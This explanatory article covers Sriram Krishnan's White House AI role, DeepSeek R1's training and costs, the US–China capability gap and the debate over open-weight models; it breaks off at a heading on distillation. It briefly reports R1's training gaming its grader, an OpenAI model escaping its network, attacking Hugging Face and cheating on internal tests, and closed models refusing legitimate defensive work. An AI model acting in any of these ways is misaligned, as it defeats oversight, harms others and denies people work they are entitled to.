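# Sriram Krishnan on DeepSeek R1 and American AI policy

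## DeepSeek R1 and Krishnan's first week at the White House

Sriram Krishnan is an American technology executive and investor who served as the White House's senior policy adviser on artificial intelligence from January 2025 to June 2026. He started the job the same week that DeepSeek, an AI company in Hangzhou, China, released its language model R1. R1 came close to the best American models in mathematics and programming. Anyone could download it, and DeepSeek charged a small fraction of what American companies charged for comparable models. White House officials called Krishnan in to explain R1, and he still describes that briefing as how he got started. He went on to argue that the United States should build AI faster, release downloadable models of its own and sell its chips to friendly countries.

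### What DeepSeek released

R1 is a reasoning model, a language model trained to work through a problem in written steps before it answers. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had released the best-known one, o1, in 2024. DeepSeek (2025) described R1 as "on par with OpenAI-o1" in its release notice of 20 January.

Unlike o1, R1 is an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download its weights (the billions of trained numbers that make it up) and run or modify them. People often loosely call such models open source, as DeepSeek did. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, one of the most permissive software licences, which allows commercial use. It also allowed users to train other models on R1's outputs, a practice known as distillation, and had already done so itself. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the company's paper on the model, describes training six smaller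 models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families, each on about 800,000 examples, most of them worked solutions from an intermediate version of R1. DeepSeek released all six.

Users could also read R1's reasoning. *Reasoning Revealed*, a news item on an earlier preview of the model, had identified this as the difference from o1. Developers who paid for access got the chain of thought too, according to Geopolitechs' *DeepSeek Launches Next-Generation Model on Par with OpenAI-o1 Official Version*. *What went into training DeepSeek R1*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, points out that a modest amount of training on such written reasoning is enough to turn an ordinary model into a competent reasoner, which may be why OpenAI hid o1's reasoning.

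OpenAI also charged developers about 27 times as much for o1 as DeepSeek charged for R1. AI companies price their models by the token, a fragment of a word. VentureBeat's *Open source DeepSeek-R1 uses pure reinforcement learning to match OpenAI o1* listed o1 at $15 per million tokens read and $60 per million written, and R1 at $0.55 and $2.19. Epoch AI doubted that R1 was so much cheaper to run, and attributed most of the price gap to OpenAI's large margins and DeepSeek's very thin ones.

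### How DeepSeek trained it

DeepSeek built R1 on V3, a general model it had released in December 2024. V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token. DeepSeek had trained V3's base version in the usual way, by having it predict the next token across 14.8 trillion tokens of text.

The new part was reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. DeepSeek's team gave the base model a question and had it write 16 answers. A program then marked each one: did the final number match the known solution, did the code pass its tests? (There was a further reward for keeping to the required layout.) The training method, group relative policy optimisation, scores every answer against its own group:

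score = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right, and count a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The update makes text like the right answers more likely and text like the wrong ones less likely, within limits on how far one step may move the model. If all 16 answers are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the question. The quality of V3 therefore mattered a great deal, because the method only works if the base model sometimes answers correctly. Epoch AI judged that having a base as good as V3 was most of the difficulty.

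After 10,400 such steps the team had a model it called R1-Zero. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest, had risen from 15.6% to 77.9%, or 86.7% when the team took the most common of many answers to each problem. The team had given it no worked solutions at this stage. Its answers grew longer during training, and the word "wait", nearly absent at first, became frequent after about step 8,000 as the model went back over its work.

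R1-Zero was hard to read and mixed Chinese with English. To get from there to R1, Guo and colleagues went back to the base model and took it through four more stages:

1. They fine-tuned it on a few thousand readable worked examples, made largely by cleaning up R1-Zero's own output.
2. They ran reinforcement learning again, with an added reward for sticking to one language.
3. They had the result write a great many solutions, kept about 600,000 correct ones, added 200,000 examples of writing, translation and the like, and fine-tuned on the lot.
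4. They ran a last round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpful and harmless answers. They confined those rewards to the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because with longer training the model found ways to please the grader without getting better.

Most of this went into making the model pleasant to use. R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME, barely above R1-Zero, but on AlpacaEval, a test of which answers people would prefer, it scored 87.6, up from R1-Zero's 24.7.

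### How it compared with o1

The paper's comparison with the December 2024 version of o1 includes these results:

| Benchmark | What it tests | R1 | o1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2024 | Contest mathematics | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| MATH-500 | Contest mathematics | 97.3% | 96.4% |
| Codeforces | Competitive programming (rating) | 2029 | 2061 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming problems | 65.9% | 63.4% |
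| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing bugs in real software | 49.2% | 48.9% |
| Aider-Polyglot | Editing code in several languages | 53.3% | 61.7% |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| MMLU | General academic knowledge | 90.8% | 91.8% |
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 30.1% | 47.0% |

R1 and o1 are level on mathematics, but R1 is clearly weaker on factual recall and on one of the two software-engineering tests. Epoch AI counted o1 ahead on 6 of the 11 scores DeepSeek gave for both models, though two of those 11 are different measures of results in the same Codeforces contests.

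DeepSeek tested R1 itself but took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because o1 was hard to access from mainland China, so the two models were not tested under identical conditions. Companies also tend to publish the benchmarks on which their models do well. Epoch AI allowed for this and still thought o1 was only slightly better overall, which seems a fair reading of the table.

### The $5.6 million

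The cost people most often attached to R1, about $5.6 million, is the estimated price of one training run of V3, not R1. It comes from DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), published a month earlier. The report measures training in hours of work by one H800, an Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market under American export controls, which limit the advanced chips and chip-making tools that companies may sell to certain countries. Training took 180,000 chip-hours per trillion tokens, or 2.664 million for 14.8 trillion tokens. Two smaller stages brought the total to 2.788 million chip-hours, at an assumed rent of $2 each.

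| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| V3: main training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| V3: extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| V3: final tuning | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| **V3 total** | **2,788,000** | **$5.576 million** |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $0.202 million |
| R1: making the training examples | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| R1: training | 41,000 | $0.082 million |
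| **R1 total, on top of V3** | **147,000** | **$0.294 million** |

DeepSeek had not yet published the figures in the lower half of the table in January 2025. Before it did, Epoch AI guessed that the step from V3 to R1 had cost about $1 million. Epoch was least sure of the size of each training batch, which it assumed was 1,024 questions with 64 answers each. A revised version of the R1 paper, which also gave the $294,000 total, reported 32 questions with 16 answers each. The table's two totals add up to about $5.9 million for the runs that led to R1.

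That sum covers rent for the hours used, but not the cost of buying the 2,048 chips on which V3 trained. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* excludes earlier research and trial runs from it, and Epoch AI notes that salaries and overheads are also left out. The R1 figure likewise omits preparatory experiments that DeepSeek ran on a smaller model, using a different chip.

The $5.6 million is believable as the price of one run, though some people suspected DeepSeek of understating it. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token, so the run's compute, the total processing it used, was 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's cluster could have done that in the reported 55 days while running at only 23% of its theoretical speed, so if anything the chip-hours look high. But the $5.6 million is a poor guide to what another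 company would have to spend before it could do that run.

### From the release to the crash

DeepSeek released R1 on the day of Donald Trump's second inauguration. Over the following week, its free chat app rose quickly in the app-store rankings. *DeepSeek panic at the app store*, a post from that time on the forum LessWrong, called R1 "by far the best open model of any kind" and expressed despair at much of the commentary about it.

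On Monday 27 January, Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI companies train on, lost 18% of its value, or $589 billion. Mok, in *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock*, counted this among the biggest falls in the history of American technology stocks. Investors feared that cheap models would mean fewer chip sales. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, responded by citing the Jevons paradox, the observation that when people learn to use a resource more efficiently, they often use more of it.

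On the 28th, Meyer (2025) wrote in *Trump seemed blindsided by the sudden rise of Chinese AI service DeepSeek* that the new administration appeared as surprised as the markets. David Sacks, Trump's "czar" for AI and cryptocurrency, offered an explanation the same day, saying that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models, as Nolan (2025) reported on the 29th in *DeepSeek used OpenAI’s model to train its competitor using ‘distillation’*. In the revised paper, Guo and colleagues concede part of this. They say that V3's base training used only ordinary web pages and e-books, but that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI models, from which V3 may have learned indirectly. They deny adding such material on purpose.

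### Krishnan and the briefing

Krishnan is from Chennai, India, and moved to the United States in 2007 to work for Microsoft. Milken Institute's *Sriram Krishnan*, a speaker biography, lists product jobs there and at Facebook and Twitter, on products including cloud computing, advertising and Twitter's home timeline. In 2021 he became a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a large Silicon Valley venture-capital firm, and later opened its London office. Trump named him as an adviser in December 2024. The choice caused a dispute on the American right, which Axios' *What to know about Sriram Krishnan, whose AI appointment sparked MAGA outrage* (2024) attributed to his support for immigration and to anti-Indian racism. In office he helped write the AI Action Plan, the administration's AI strategy of July 2025, and, according to The American Conservative's *Senior AI Advisor to Leave Trump Administration*,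 was instrumental in a December 2025 order limiting state regulation of AI. He left at the end of June 2026, though the Revolving Door Project, a group that tracks government appointees, notes that Sacks expected him to continue as an "outside adviser".

Web searches turn up no post by Krishnan or interview with him about R1 from 20 to 31 January 2025, although they miss most of what people write on X. Information about what he did that week comes from two much later accounts.

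*The Architects of AI Are TIME's 2025 Person of the Year* (Campbell and two colleagues, 11 December 2025) says that officials summoned Krishnan in Trump's first week back, while he was still waiting for his government badge. It says he felt "both vindicated and alarmed", which is the reporters' own wording, published nearly eleven months after the event. They write that he felt vindicated because he had spent a year telling friends, colleagues and podcast listeners that the United States had to beat China in AI by building as fast as possible and cutting red tape.

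Krishnan gave his own account in *Inside White House AI Policy*, an episode of the legal podcast Law Disrupted recorded on 28 July 2026. He says he went to the White House on a guest pass a few hours before his swearing-in because people "all the way to the Oval Office", including the President, wanted to know what DeepSeek was and why it was doing so well. He remembers the pressing question at the time as whether the Chinese could do these things very cheaply, but does not say how he answered it.

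The two accounts agree on the main point, but neither gives a date. Krishnan's service formally began on 20 January, which would put the briefing on the day of R1's release. That seems early for a President to be asking about a model from Hangzhou, so perhaps Krishnan was sworn in later that week. If TIME has the week right, the White House was asking about DeepSeek before Nvidia's shares fell and was somewhat less surprised than it appeared to outsiders.

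Campbell also mentions the briefing alongside two decisions from the same week, Trump's order scrapping Joe Biden's AI policies and the announcement of Stargate, a $500 billion plan for data centres. Projects of that size take more than a few days to prepare, so R1 can hardly have caused them, but it gave people who already wanted to move fast a reason to think they were right.

According to Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025), Krishnan said earlier, in September 2025, that the race with China was about getting most of the world to use American chips, models and applications, which the administration calls the American AI stack. Dean Ball, who also worked on the Action Plan, gave TIME the remark about R1 that sounds most like a White House verdict: "It was a wake-up call that we needed."

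## How close China is, and the case for building faster

Krishnan argues for acceleration, the policy of building and deploying AI as fast as possible with few regulatory barriers. His argument has four steps:

1. The United States leads China in AI, but only narrowly.
2. The race matters for both the economy and national security.
3. Regulation slows American companies, especially when each state writes its own.
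4. The government should therefore clear the way.

Krishnan made most of this case at two conferences in September 2025 and in his Law Disrupted interview of July 2026, about a month after he left office. At the first conference, Politico's AI & Tech Summit on 16 September, he spoke of "an existential race with China" and said of American AI companies, "let them cook". The slogan came from David Sacks, whom Krishnan credited when he repeated a version of it in the interview.

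He also told the Politico audience that the United States could have "an insurmountable lead" if it built decisively, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump AI Advisor Touts Plan to Secure U.S. Leadership* (2025). That meant building data centres and power supply, making sure American companies had the resources to compete, and getting the world to use American technology. He compared AI to the internet in the 1990s, which heavy rules might have stifled. The AI Action Plan, which he and Sacks had spent six months producing, takes a similar approach. Goldman (2025) counted more than 90 recommendations in it, including loosening federal and state rules thought to hold AI back.

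By July 2026 Krishnan was describing America's lead more cautiously. He told Law Disrupted that the race was "ours to lose" but that the lead was small, because it had proved quite possible to build open-weight models very close to the best closed ones. When the host, lawyer John Quinn, doubted that America was ahead at all, Krishnan asked which models Quinn used (Claude and OpenAI's) and which AI companies had attracted the most capital. Both questions concern customers and money more than model capability, which fits how he defines winning.

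### What counts as winning

At an Axios event the day after the Politico summit, Krishnan called the race a "business strategy" and said that "the metric is market share", meaning the share of the world's AI that runs on the American stack (Axios, 2025). He suggested counting the tokens that models process as one way to measure that share, though Axios thought this would be much harder than it sounds, particularly for Chinese models. Open-weight models make the counting harder still, because people can run them on their own machines, where nobody else sees the tokens.

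Under this definition, the United States could have the best models and still lose if most of the world settled for Chinese models that, like R1, were nearly as good and much cheaper. Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025) pointed out that the definition also makes American companies' sales abroad, including sales to China, especially important.

Mark Beall, a former Defense Department official, told a House committee in June 2025 that the United States was in two AI races with China (Beall, 2025). One is for commercial dominance, which is roughly the race Krishnan describes. The other is to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person. Market share is a poor guide to who is ahead in that race or whether anyone could control the result. Krishnan's word "existential" seems to suit this second race better than a contest over sales.

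### From years behind to months behind

Sacks made the best-known claim about what R1 revealed. He told Bloomberg that before DeepSeek, people had thought Chinese models were years behind, and then "we realized that they are only months behind". Tom's Hardware's *White House crypto and AI adviser warns China catching up* reported the remark after the administration withdrew Biden's worldwide limits on AI chip exports (the diffusion rule) in May 2025.

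People may well have believed what Sacks said they did, but the actual gap had been a matter of months for some time. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025. The gap was never less than four months or more than 14. So R1 mostly corrected a mistaken belief about how far behind China was.

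The most detailed measurement since then comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests AI models. CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, the company's flagship model, in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the American frontier. CAISI borrowed a method from school testing, where examiners work out how able each student is and how hard each question is from the same set of results. For an AI model attempting a task:

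chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − capability))

If the two are equal, the model succeeds half the time. CAISI found the capabilities and difficulties that best fitted the results, giving equal weight to each of five subject areas, and then converted capability to a scale on which 200 extra points roughly triple the odds of success. These are most of the results:

| Benchmark | What it tests | DeepSeek V4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
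| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| PortBench | Rewriting software in another language | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Abstract reasoning | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing bugs in real software | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| FrontierScience | Expert-level science | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 90% | 91% | 96% |
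| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Contest mathematics | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Contest mathematics | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| **Overall capability** | **Points on CAISI's scale** | **800** | **999** | **1260** |

GPT-5.5 scored 460 points higher than V4, so its odds of solving a given task are about 13 times as high. On a task that V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. V4's overall score was close to that of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

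DeepSeek's own figures implied a gap of only about two months. But DeepSeek chose which benchmarks to report, while CAISI fixed its list before seeing the results. CAISI also included two tests that it had reason to think no developer had trained on, PortBench and the semi-private part of ARC-AGI-2. V4 is 33 or 34 points behind GPT-5.5 on those two tests and almost level in mathematics. Perhaps DeepSeek tuned V4 for well-known tests, or the mathematics tests have become too easy to separate good models. Either way, CAISI's figure is the better guide to how a model will do on unfamiliar work.

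Some other estimates are smaller. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Many of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, but this isn't quite a comparison of countries. The UK's AI Security Institute put the gap for open models at four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

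After the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, some people said that China had closed the gap with America. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) said the model had "all but erased" the American lead, after it beat Anthropic's and OpenAI's top models in a test of front-end coding. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, also argued that China had caught up (Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*). But government testers found K3 significantly weaker than the newest American models at hacking tasks (UK AISI and CAISI, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thought it was at least four months behind overall and probably about six (*On Kimi K3*). He added that "the months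 are denser now", meaning that models improve faster than they did, so a six-month gap is a bigger difference in capability than it used to be.

News reports often give the gap as a percentage instead, and these figures look much smaller:

- 2.7% in Stanford's AI Index, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026) in April.
- 6% in June, down from 9% in May, in Bloomberg Intelligence figures reported by *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026).
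- About 3% in October, according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in a Chinese state newspaper.

A few per cent and eight months can both be right. Two models can score within a few points of each other on tests that both have nearly mastered, as V4 and GPT-5.5 do in mathematics, and be far apart on harder work. Gaps in months have their own problem, because companies release models at irregular intervals. scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, explains that one can match a Chinese model to the American model just above it or just below it, or fit a trend line through each country's models, and get different answers. (CAISI fits trend lines.)

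Together, the tests put China roughly four to eight months behind the United States during 2026. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported in late November that the gap could grow to nine months. These estimates support the first step in Krishnan's argument, that the American lead is real but small.

### Was R1 a Sputnik moment?

Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of Krishnan's old firm, called R1 a "Sputnik moment" (Engelsberg Ideas, *China's AI Sputnik moment is not what it seems*). The Soviet Union shocked Americans in October 1957 by putting the first satellite into orbit, and the United States responded with the space race. Zakaria, in *DeepSeek has created a 21st-century Sputnik moment*, thought R1 was in some ways the bigger event. Few people in 1957 believed the Soviet economy as a whole was more advanced than America's, whereas DeepSeek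 was a private company competing with American ones at what they did best.

Against the Sputnik comparison, CSIS's *DeepSeek’s Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race* notes that the Soviets built Sputnik largely without American expertise or resources. DeepSeek trained on Nvidia chips. RUSI's *What Would a ‘Sputnik Moment’ for US–China AI Competition Look Like?* proposes testing whether a development puts the rival country ahead, as Sputnik did for the Soviet Union. R1 did not put China ahead. Malik (2025) argues in *DeepSeek and the Not-So-Sputnik Moment* that the comparison revealed more about American neuroses than about DeepSeek.

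People who followed the field closely were also less surprised. The economist Samuel Hammond wrote that week that DeepSeek's models were impressive but "within the envelope of what an informed observer should expect". Dean Ball, who had not yet joined the administration, wrote that R1 should not have been a surprise and did not mean America's lead was over. He had bet that a Chinese developer would replicate o1 within three months of its release.

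Ball later told Campbell that R1 had been a wake-up call and had set the tone for the competition and for the speed with which America had to move. Some accounts credit the remark to Krishnan, but it is Ball's. Ball himself hadn't needed a wake-up call, so he presumably meant that R1 was one for other people.

### What R1 changed in Washington

The dates leave little room for R1 to have caused the administration's first decisions on AI:

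| Date (January 2025) | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 20 | DeepSeek releases R1; Trump takes office and revokes Biden's main order on AI |
| 21 | Trump announces Stargate, the data-centre plan |
| 23 | Trump signs the order setting a new AI policy, which also starts work on the Action Plan |
| 27 | Nvidia's shares plunge |

All three policy decisions came before the market panic. Even if Krishnan had briefed officials by the 21st or the 23rd, Stargate and his case for building faster both predated R1.

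R1 made the case easier to argue. That week, for example, Ball said that R1 was no surprise, then called for a federal law to override the "torrent" of state AI rules, partly because competition with China would now be fierce. He had already wanted that law, and R1 gave him a timely reason for it.

R1 probably had more influence on the details of the Action Plan, such as its support for American open-weight models. The plan also directed CAISI to test Chinese models and publish the results, an instruction CAISI cited when it published its first evaluation of DeepSeek in 2025. Officials would very likely have given Chinese models less attention had R1 flopped.

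### Whether regulation is what slows America down

"We don't want California to set the rules for AI," Krishnan said at the Politico summit, citing the race with China as one reason. He told Law Disrupted that a startup that has to satisfy 50 states must hire lawyers before it can launch a model, and that the largest states, California and New York, end up deciding for everyone. He wants Congress to pass one national law built on what he calls the four Cs: creators' rights, communities near data centres, children's safety, and censorship, by which he means bias in models. Until then, he said, Trump's December 2025 order gives the administration tools to stop state laws it considers onerous.

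Some Republicans dislike this too. Campbell reported that, after a September 2025 hearing on the harms of chatbots, Senator Josh Hawley asked, "Is it worth killing our own children to get a leg up on China?" Krishnan can answer that children's safety is one of his four Cs, but in July 2026 he could say only that he was hopeful Congress would act.

His evidence that regulation slows American AI is thin. He told Law Disrupted that he could not use Meta's Muse Spark while travelling in Europe, because Meta had found European rules too complicated. Meta lost some users as a result, which matters if winning means market share, but it had still built the model. His other main example was SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Krishnan said it would have made open-weight models illegal in practice, because the heads of AI companies would have faced personal criminal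 liability. This overstates the bill. The version Newsom vetoed relied on civil penalties and was aimed at models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. DeepSeek's V3 training run used about 3% of that compute.

Krishnan said the American lead is small because building models close to the frontier had turned out to be very possible. He did not blame regulation. If catching up is that easy, American companies that go faster may give their followers something better to copy, which would weaken the case for building faster.

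How much this matters depends on where Chinese progress comes from. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, a post of 1 December 2026, tilmanr and Schaeffer separate what Chinese companies achieve with their own chips, talent and data from what they get from America, for example through distillation, smuggled chips and espionage. They think distillation, which American companies could do something about, is plausibly a large part of it. They want to know how big the gap would be if America slowed down. If Chinese companies rely heavily on American models, they would slow down too, and the United States would lose less of its lead than Krishnan's argument implies. His case is much stronger if they rely mostly on their own work.

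### The risks of racing

In January 2025, Mowshowitz mainly feared that Washington would overreact. R1 reminded him of the missile gap, the mistaken American belief in the late 1950s that the Soviet Union had pulled ahead in missiles. He worried that if Americans believed they were behind, the country would get locked into a race to build AI as capable as people, and developers would drop any safety measure that slowed them down. He allowed that racing might be reasonable if DeepSeek were about to get there first and no deal with China was possible. Nearly two years later, Chinese models are still months behind American ones.

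Krishnan does not accept that building faster means ignoring the risks. He told Law Disrupted that the administration was "incredibly cognizant" of them and thought more technology and innovation were the best way to handle them. By then it had also slowed the release of some of the most advanced American models because of their hacking abilities. When Quinn asked whether this was a reversal, Krishnan said it was not, because the government could oppose red tape and still want time to protect banks, power plants and water systems before attackers got hold of such a model. He wanted a few days' notice from a handful of companies, without licences or months of approvals.

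This is a real but narrow limit on acceleration. It covers hacking and perhaps a few other dangerous abilities, and it relies on goodwill. When Quinn asked whether the government could block a release outright, Krishnan called the question "theoretical and moot", because the companies and the government had been cooperating so well. That reasonably describes a few American companies in the summer of 2026, but their cooperation doesn't protect against a model that a Chinese company releases for anyone to download.

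## Open models and the fear of Chinese dominance

DeepSeek published R1's weights, so any company could put the model on its own servers, train it further on its own data and sell the result. R1 would have mattered less if DeepSeek had offered it only through its own app and paid service. Governments could have blocked the service, and customers would have had to send their data to China.

Running the largest open models takes a lot of hardware. R1, like V3, has 671 billion parameters, which fill about 671 gigabytes at one byte each, far more than an ordinary computer's memory holds. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, and running its most capable version takes several million dollars' worth of Nvidia chips, according to Semafor's *Kimi K3 threatens AI business models* (2026). So most people who use these models go through a hosting company. Any number of hosts can offer the same model,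 which helps keep the price down.

A Chinese model can spread this way without its users noticing. In March 2026 Cursor, an American company that makes a coding tool, launched Composer 2. Tunguz (2026), in *Cursor, Kimi & the Open Source Imperative*, pointed out that the $50 billion company had built this flagship model on Chinese weights.

China's gain is less obvious. The developer of a downloaded model doesn't see its users' data and can't switch the model off. If an American company runs a Kimi model on Nvidia chips inside an American product, two of the three layers of Krishnan's American stack are still American. The worry is more about later versions. Developers who build their tools around one family of models will want the next version, and only the original company can supply it. Ben Brooks suggested on a Lawfare podcast that China might use open-weight models to spread its technology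 around the world and make other countries depend on it.

Beijing could also cut off the supply of open models. Webster (2026) recalls in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that observers have predicted since R1 that the Chinese government would force its companies to close their models, but the companies have kept releasing open ones. In a July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping called on countries to "encourage open source and openness" but also asked for security and controllability. Webster thinks Beijing has not yet decided how to balance these aims.

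### Krishnan's case for American open models

Krishnan gave his reasons for wanting open models in his July 2026 interview with Law Disrupted. He said many companies want a frontier model only for work that needs one. For everything else, they want to control the model, fine-tune it, or pay less than "frontier token margins" allow. He also saw a security benefit, because users can inspect and change an open model in ways that may not be possible with a closed one.

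Krishnan's example was an incident from about a week earlier, in which one of OpenAI's models broke out of its network and attacked Hugging Face, the main site where developers share open models. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, reported that OpenAI had confirmed the attack and that its models had been trying to cheat on internal tests. Krishnan said Hugging Face asked the leading closed models to help with its defence, but they refused because the work looked like hacking. It then used a Chinese open model, which did the job well. He called this "a wonderful advertisement for open weight models", though he would have much preferred an American one.

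The story shows a real drawback of relying on closed models, but Krishnan himself partly blamed "way too aggressive refusal rates", and a company can fix those without releasing weights, for example by giving vetted defenders a version that refuses less. Open weights would still have had some advantage, because Hugging Face would have needed approval for that version before the attack began.

Control, customisation and cost are reasons to use a good open model from any country, but Krishnan wanted American ones mainly because of the race with China. He mentioned Nvidia's Nemotron, Google's Gemma and a model from the startup Thinking Machines, and said American open models were "near the Chinese models, but probably not ahead". He thought it "absolutely important" that America find a way to win.

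### What the AI Action Plan offers

The Action Plan gives a fuller argument for why the models should be American. It says that open models could become global standards in parts of business and academic research, which gives them "geostrategic value", and that America needs leading ones "founded on American values". Interconnects' *The White House's plan for open models & AI research* reproduces the passage with comments by Nathan Lambert, a researcher who was campaigning for an "American DeepSeek".

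The plan's other reasons are close to Krishnan's. Startups can use open models without depending on a closed provider. Many businesses and governments hold sensitive data they cannot send to a closed provider. Academics often need a model's weights and training data to run rigorous experiments.

It then recommends five actions to federal agencies:

- Help to create a better financial market for compute.
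- Work with technology companies to give researchers more computing power, models and data through the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a federal pilot programme.
- Lay the foundations for running NAIRR over the long term.
- Publish a new national plan for AI research and development.
- Bring interested parties together to encourage small and medium-sized businesses to adopt open models.

The first of these addresses the two- or three-year commitment that a startup or laboratory often has to make to get a low price on 1,000 AI chips. The plan suggests spot and forward markets like those for commodities. A startup could buy a few weeks of computing at today's price on a spot market, or use a forward market to fix a price now for computing it will need later.

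None of the five pays anyone to build a leading open model. The plan calls the choice to release one "fundamentally up to the developer", and Lambert noted that American companies had seen little business value in doing so. He welcomed the passage overall but warned that if the government spreads its computing power across all of academia, no single university will have enough to train a large model.

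This may be about as much as the White House could do alone. Lambert observed that the executive branch has few ways to hand out money or make rules, but can send a signal to everyone else. That signal had changed since Biden's order on AI, which dealt with open models mostly by requiring them, like other models, to be tested before release if their training took more than 10²⁶ operations.

The plan also called for CAISI to study whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points. Lambert took this as a sign that the administration was unlikely to ban DeepSeek or Qwen soon. He was right about the near term, but a year later officials were reportedly considering a ban on Chinese open models.

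### Which open models people use

OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since 2019, in August 2025, within weeks of the Action Plan. The plan can't have caused the decision to release an open model, which OpenAI had announced by the end of March and Lawfare had covered in a podcast. R1, which came out about two months before the announcement, is a likelier influence.

Most of the available figures on adoption come from investors in AI. *The U.S. should build open models, not ban them*, by the venture-capital firm Foundation Capital, uses data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can buy access to hundreds of models. Ramaswamy and Perault (2026) wrote *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI* for Andreessen Horowitz, Krishnan's former firm.

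| Measure | Figure | Period | Reported by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chinese open models' share of tokens from US firms | Under 10%, rising to over 60% | Early 2025 to July 2026 | Foundation Capital |
| Chinese open models in OpenRouter's top ten | 9 | July 2026 | Foundation Capital |
| Chinese open models' share of usage | Up to 30% | Some weeks of 2025 | Ramaswamy and Perault |
| Open-source developers using Chinese tools | 80% | By April 2026 | Ramaswamy and Perault |
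| Downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models | Over 700 million | By April 2026 | Ramaswamy and Perault |

The 60% is much higher than China's share of all American AI use. OpenRouter suits developers who compare prices and switch between models, and its data leave out companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. The 80% likewise leaves out everyone who uses only closed models. Downloads are a poor measure of use, since one company can download the same model many times and another can download it once and serve millions of people.

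The rise from under 10% to over 60% is harder to dismiss, because OpenRouter had much the same bias at the start. The rise also began before K3. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that companies were already moving from premium models to cheaper Chinese ones when K3 came out. If winning means market share, as Krishnan says, the United States lost a lot of ground in open models during his 18 months in office.

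Nvidia was the only American company left in OpenRouter's top ten, so gpt-oss had not held a place there. One reason may be the pace of releases. Tunguz, also an investor, calculated in March 2026 that Chinese open models were five times fresher than American ones and that their developers updated them three times as often.

According to Forlini, the ban that officials were reportedly considering by July 2026 was meant to prevent a crippling cybersecurity incident and keep America's lead. Newcomer reported that users of all kinds feared they would have to pay far higher prices without the Chinese models.

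### Nobody can recall released weights

A company that keeps a model on its own servers can watch for misuse, close a customer's account or withdraw the model. Forlini reports that in June 2026 the Trump administration effectively forced Anthropic to take two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, off the market over security concerns. No government could have done that to R1 once people had their own copies.

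Anyone who has the weights can also train a model further until it stops refusing dangerous requests, and the original developer may never find out. Krishnan said of open models that "you are free to do with it as you want". That freedom helped Hugging Face defend itself, but it would help an attacker in the same way.

The danger grows as the models improve. In January 2025 DeepSeek said it hoped to make open-source AGI (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can) "a reality for everyone". Zvi Mowshowitz believed the company intended to do it, but he expected the Chinese Communist Party to object eventually, because the party wants to stay in control and nobody can control a model that people run for themselves. Nearly two years later Chinese companies are still releasing model weights, so it would be unwise to count on Beijing to stop them.

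This objection also makes Krishnan's preferred safeguard, a few days' notice to the government before release, look weaker. Officials would have only those few days to act on a problem with an open model, whereas the developer of a closed model can still restrict it after release. Krishnan did not tell Law Disrupted whether he would treat open and closed models differently.

### Distillation and the charge of theft

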